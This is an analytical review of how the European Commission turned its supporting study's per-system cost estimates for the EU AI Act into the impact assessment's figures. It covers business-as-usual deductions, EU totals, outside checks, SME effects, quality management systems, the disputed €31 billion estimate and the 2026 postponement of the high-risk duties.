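The final report only partly met the second opinion's demand about costs. The figures stayed the same, but the department expanded the annex on methods, listed where it had departed from the supporting study, and added a passage on SMEs. These additions let a reader reconstruct most of the estimate, but the department did not explain several of its choices.

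### The five cost items

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, used the Standard Cost Model. In this method, analysts list the tasks that a rule creates, estimate how long each takes, and multiply the time by an hourly wage. The researchers then added some purchases and extra staff. They did this for an imaginary average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop:

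| Requirement | Study's estimate | What the Commission did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Counted about two thirds |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Counted about two thirds |
| Provision of information | €3,627 | Counted about two thirds |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left it out as normal business practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Assigned it to users, at €5,000–8,000 a year |
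| **Total** | **€29,277** | **€6,000–7,000 for the supplier** |

The study's total is about 17% of the system's cost of €170,000. The inputs are rough. The €170,000 figure comes from three commercial websites, although the researchers say its exact value matters little because they asked experts to judge the costs relative to it.

The hourly wage matters more, because the cost items for data and information consist entirely of working hours, so doubling the wage would double them. The study uses €32, the EU average for the information and communication sector, which most experts at a workshop thought too low for AI specialists. The Commission responded in a footnote that these experts work in more advanced economies and that an EU average is reasonable. That does not answer their objection, which was that AI specialists earn more than the sector average.

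The study also leaves out external legal advice, for which it found rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour. It follows the requirements in the Commission's 2020 White Paper, and its five cost items include no separate amount for some duties in the later proposal, such as reporting incidents after a system is on sale. The Commission nevertheless describes the result as the "theoretical maximum of costs".

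### From €29,277 to €6,000–7,000

The Commission first removed the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy. It argued that any firm selling AI has to make sure its product works, so only firms with poor procedures would face this cost. That is reasonable for basic accuracy tests, but the item also includes €5,000 for outside security testing, which not every firm would otherwise buy. The Commission is also inconsistent in counting a benefit from the accuracy and robustness requirements but no cost. It expects greater safety benefits from option 4 partly because every AI system would have to meet them.

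Next, the Commission moved the cost of human oversight to the firms that use AI, since they would have to pay someone to supervise the system. This is sensible, but it then left this cost out of its totals for the EU. One supplier may have many users. If 100 employers bought the same recruitment system and each needed the estimated amount of oversight, they would together spend €500,000 to €800,000 a year, far more than the supplier's €6,000 to €7,000.

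The three remaining items add up to €10,780, which the Commission rounds to about €10,000. It then deducts roughly a third as the business-as-usual factor, the share of the cost that firms would bear even without the law. The study's exact factor is 36.37%, which would leave €6,859. (In the annex, the Commission gives the factor as 36.67% in one paragraph and 36.37% in the next.)

This last deduction is hard to justify on top of the first. The study applied the factor to all five items together, which reduced the total from €29,277 to €18,629. Removing robustness alone reduces it to €18,544, so that step already removes as much normal practice as the study allowed for. The Commission then deducted another third of the suppliers' remaining costs. In all, it treated about 70% of the suppliers' costs as normal practice, whereas the study assumed at most 50%, even for the best-prepared sector.

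The Commission gives no separate evidence about how much of the work other than robustness firms already do. They may do a third of it, as well as all the robustness work, but the Commission would need that evidence to assume so. Without the second deduction, the cost per system would be €10,780.

The Commission also presents the €6,000 to €7,000 as a one-off cost, while Renda and colleagues call their €29,277 an annual cost. Their study is ambiguous, because it multiplies this figure by the number of systems developed in a year, which would suit a one-off cost. But the researchers say they focused mainly on continuing costs and thought it "almost futile" to estimate one-off costs for the whole economy before the requirements and testing standards were clear. About €3,200 of the documentation item appears to be a twentieth of a full-time post for a year, and a firm that has to keep records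 will presumably need someone to do so the next year too. The Commission does not list the change from an annual to a one-off cost among its departures from the study.

### Where the business-as-usual factor comes from

The annex refers to the relevant section of the study as the source for the factor, but that section is mostly a chain of assumptions.

Renda and colleagues started from an index of how intensively each sector uses data. They assumed that the information technology sector, which had the highest score, could avoid 50% of the costs, and scaled the other sectors in proportion to their scores. Transport had about 11% of the technology sector's score, so it could avoid about 6% of the costs. The average across sectors was only about 9% in 2020.

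The researchers got from 9% to 36% by assuming that the other sectors would quickly catch up with the technology sector. They raised each sector's preparedness by only 5% in 2021 and 10% the year after, but then by 50%, 75% and finally 100% over the next three years, so that it would reach the technology sector's level in 2025. They chose these rates because they expected the law to arrive in 2022 and firms to learn from complying with it.

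A business-as-usual factor is meant to capture what firms would do without the law, but most of this one reflects what they would learn because of the law. In the annex, the Commission describes the growth as an extrapolation from recent years, but the study did not calculate the yearly increases that way.

The deduction also depends heavily on the year chosen. For 2022, when the study assumed the law would take effect, the same method gives a deduction of about 10%. The three items would then cost a supplier about €9,700 per system.

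### The totals for the EU

The Commission calculated its total for the EU in three steps:

1. It divided the €6,000–7,000 by €170,000 and called the result "roughly 4-5%". The exact range is 3.5% to 4.1%.
2. It applied the 4–5% to €65 billion, the higher of two forecasts of AI investment in the EU in 2025, and got about €3 billion.
3. It assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, which gave €100 million to €500 million.

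Without rounding, the same steps give roughly €130 million to €400 million, so the rounding does not make the law look cheaper. The total covers only 2025, because the €65 billion is the forecast for that year.

The forecasts are much less certain than the arithmetic. The lower forecast was about €32 billion, less than half the higher one. The researchers derived both from market research firms' worldwide figures by assuming that the EU's share would stay at 22%, its share of the AI software market in 2019.

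The high-risk share has no source. The Commission reasoned that the category was for exceptional circumstances, so it should cover no more than 5% to 15% of applications. It acknowledged that a precise estimate was impossible until legislators had settled the list. Renda and colleagues had assumed 10%. Applying a share of applications to an amount of investment is also valid only if high-risk systems cost the same as others, but a system for controlling a power grid may well cost more than a chatbot.

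The Commission thought actual costs would probably be lower, because firms that make high-risk systems already take more care than average. This may be true, but it is another reason to measure current practice in those firms.

The estimate for public authorities has even less support. The annex on methods contains no calculation for the figure of one to 25 full-time posts per member state. The summary table lists five posts at EU level, but the chapter on impacts lists ten.

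### The cost of outside checks

Most suppliers of stand-alone high-risk systems would check their own compliance. An outside body would have to check AI safety components in certain products. It would also have to check remote biometric identification systems unless the supplier had applied harmonised standards. The Commission estimated that reviewing a system's documentation would take one to two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500. That is 2% to 4% of the assumed cost of a system, and the Commission rounded the range to 2% to 5%. It then assumed that 5% of all AI systems would need an outside check, for a total of about €100 million.

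The study's main estimate for a new outside check was much higher, at €23,000 per system. This included €4,800 for the firm's own paperwork and €18,200 for the outside body to review documents, audit data and test the system. If the system was part of a product that already needed a check, the cost fell to €16,800. The Commission's lower figure comes from a different procedure in the study, in which the outside body audits the firm's quality management system and then only reviews the documents for each product. Even under that procedure, the researchers added €10,000 to €30,000 for the firm to write those documents.

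The Commission does not explain this choice in its list of departures from the study, although the choice affects the estimate more than some of the changes it does explain. Renda and colleagues cited French and Dutch security certificates, which cost €25,000 to €40,000, as evidence that their €23,000 figure was realistic. The Commission instead cites the same certificates to put its estimate of €3,000 to €7,500 into perspective, which makes that estimate look modest.

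The study estimated that compliance and outside checks would cost a total of €1.45 billion in 2025, assuming that every high-risk system needed an outside check. The Commission's estimate was at most about €600 million.

### The €31 billion estimate

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the US think tank ITIF, published a far higher figure in July 2021. Its analyst Benjamin Mueller estimated that the law would cost European businesses €31 billion by 2025, when the annual cost would exceed €10 billion, according to Tech Monitor. The Center said in a summary, ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), that it had excluded effects it could not quantify, such as less investment in start-ups.

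The €31 billion figure can be reproduced by taking 17% of €182 billion, the higher forecast for AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025. The calculation therefore applies the full cost to every AI system, including the large majority that the main requirements would not cover.

*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), by the researchers who wrote the supporting study, objected to this. It pointed out that the study had assumed only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and that even the firms with those systems already did some of the work. It also rejected Mueller's claim that about 35% of sectors by value were high-risk, because the proposal lists particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for instance, the proposal covers systems that assess students or decide on admission, but not most other school software.

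CEPS was defending its own work, which the Commission had paid for, but it was clearly right about the €31 billion figure. At a high-risk share of 10%, Mueller's method would give about €3 billion over five years, even with no deduction for normal practice. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021) pointed to the ties between Mueller's think tank and industry. Those ties are worth knowing about, but they do not show what is wrong with the figure.

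Mueller had also attributed the study's figures to the Commission's impact assessment. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, warned that the study and the assessment must be treated as separate sources because the Commission had left out some cost categories.

Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) later raised a better objection to the totals. In *More Than Meets The AI*, they argued that the proposal defined AI so broadly that it would cover a wide range of ordinary software. If so, basing the estimate on forecasts of the AI market could make it too low. The size of the effect would depend on how much of that software had a high-risk use.

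### The effect on SMEs

In section 6.1.4 of the final report, the "SME test", the Commission gave a contradictory answer to the Board's question about the combined effect of costs and support.

The Commission argues that most SMEs would be unaffected because they do not make high-risk systems. It accepts that SMEs that do make them would in principle suffer more than large firms, since they have fewer products and customers to spread the costs over and less money to absorb them. But it expects them to gain more from public trust, legal certainty and a single set of rules. It concludes that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs".

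In response to the second opinion, the department added a more cautious passage at the end of the section. In it, the Commission says it cannot accurately put a monetary value on the support. Free advice helps, but learning about the requirements is only a small part of the cost. Free testing facilities help firms that need expensive equipment more than those that only write software. Support would therefore not fully offset the costs, and whether some SMEs stay out of certain high-risk markets would depend on the competition and the technology.

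The second answer is more credible and addresses the Board's question fairly directly. The department should have revised the earlier conclusion to match.

The Commission also compares the costs with firms' average annual value added, which is roughly their sales minus what they buy from other firms. Wages and profits both come out of it. The percentages below follow from the Commission's figures:

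| | Average SME | Average micro-enterprise (under ten employees) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual value added | €174,000 | €69,000 |
| Compliance (€6,000–7,000) | 3–4% | 9–10% |
| Compliance and an outside check (€9,000–14,500) | 5–8% | 13–21% |

Large enterprises average €71.6 million in value added, so the same costs would be negligible for them. But these averages are a poor guide to AI developers, because an ordinary firm with €69,000 of value added is unlikely to develop a €170,000 system. The Commission would have needed figures on small developers' revenues and profits to judge whether the costs would keep them out of the market.

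### The dispute over quality management systems

The largest cost that the Commission left out is that of a quality management system. Under the proposal, every provider of a high-risk system would need one, including those that check their own compliance. For a firm with 100 employees, Renda and colleagues made the following estimates, which include audits, an information security system and the assessment of one product:

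| | No quality management system yet | Existing system to upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| One-off costs | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
| Continuing costs per year | €71,400 | €71,400 |

(The study's own table has the two column headings the wrong way round, as its text makes clear.)

The researchers treated about half of most one-off costs as fixed, regardless of firm size. By their formula, a firm with ten employees and no system would pay roughly €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year, more than the average SME's annual value added. They warned that this cost could keep new firms out of the market, but also cautioned against overstating the law's negative effects.

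The evidence for these amounts is thin. They come from two interviews with one health software expert at Philips, and six of the 11 respondents to a workshop survey found them the most realistic. Medical devices are also subject to unusually strict rules, so a supplier of recruitment software might manage with something simpler.

The Commission leaves the costs out on the grounds that suppliers of high-risk AI generally have a quality system already. This is convincing for manufacturers of regulated products, because product safety law often requires one. For stand-alone systems, the Commission says only that suppliers will often have one or introduce one because of public scrutiny. Its example is facial recognition in public places, which is a very controversial use. It offers no evidence about firms that sell software for credit scoring, education or recruitment, where a start-up might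 well have no formal quality system.

The argument also does not cover the cost of upgrading and auditing an existing system. The Commission gives only a daily rate for the audit, but the study's figures imply 21 to 42 days for a firm with 100 employees, which would cost €32,550 to €65,100 at the study's daily rate. The department had enough information to give a total, at least as an example.

Mueller used these costs to claim that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS replied that its original numbers were different and that he had probably added the one-off and annual costs together. This part of the reply is weaker, because the study also adds them, for a first-year total of €401,450. CEPS was right that only a firm with no quality management system would pay the full amount, and that later products would cost less. The figure is the top of the range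 for a firm with 100 employees, so it is a poor guide to what a typical small supplier would pay. The Commission's estimate of zero is an equally poor guide for a firm that has to set up a quality management system from scratch.

### The postponement of the high-risk duties

Nobody can yet compare these estimates with what firms spend under the full rules. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, two years after the study had assumed it would take effect. The duties for high-risk systems did not apply in 2025, the year of the Commission's forecast. That year the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a programme to reduce regulatory burdens. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

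Some firms will have spent money preparing, so surveys could provide early evidence. But researchers would have to separate those costs from the cost of work the firms would have done anyway, the same problem that made the business-as-usual factor so uncertain. The delay also gives firms more time to learn before the duties apply, which could lower their initial costs. Unless the EU changes the dates again, 2029 will be the first full year in which all the high-risk duties apply.
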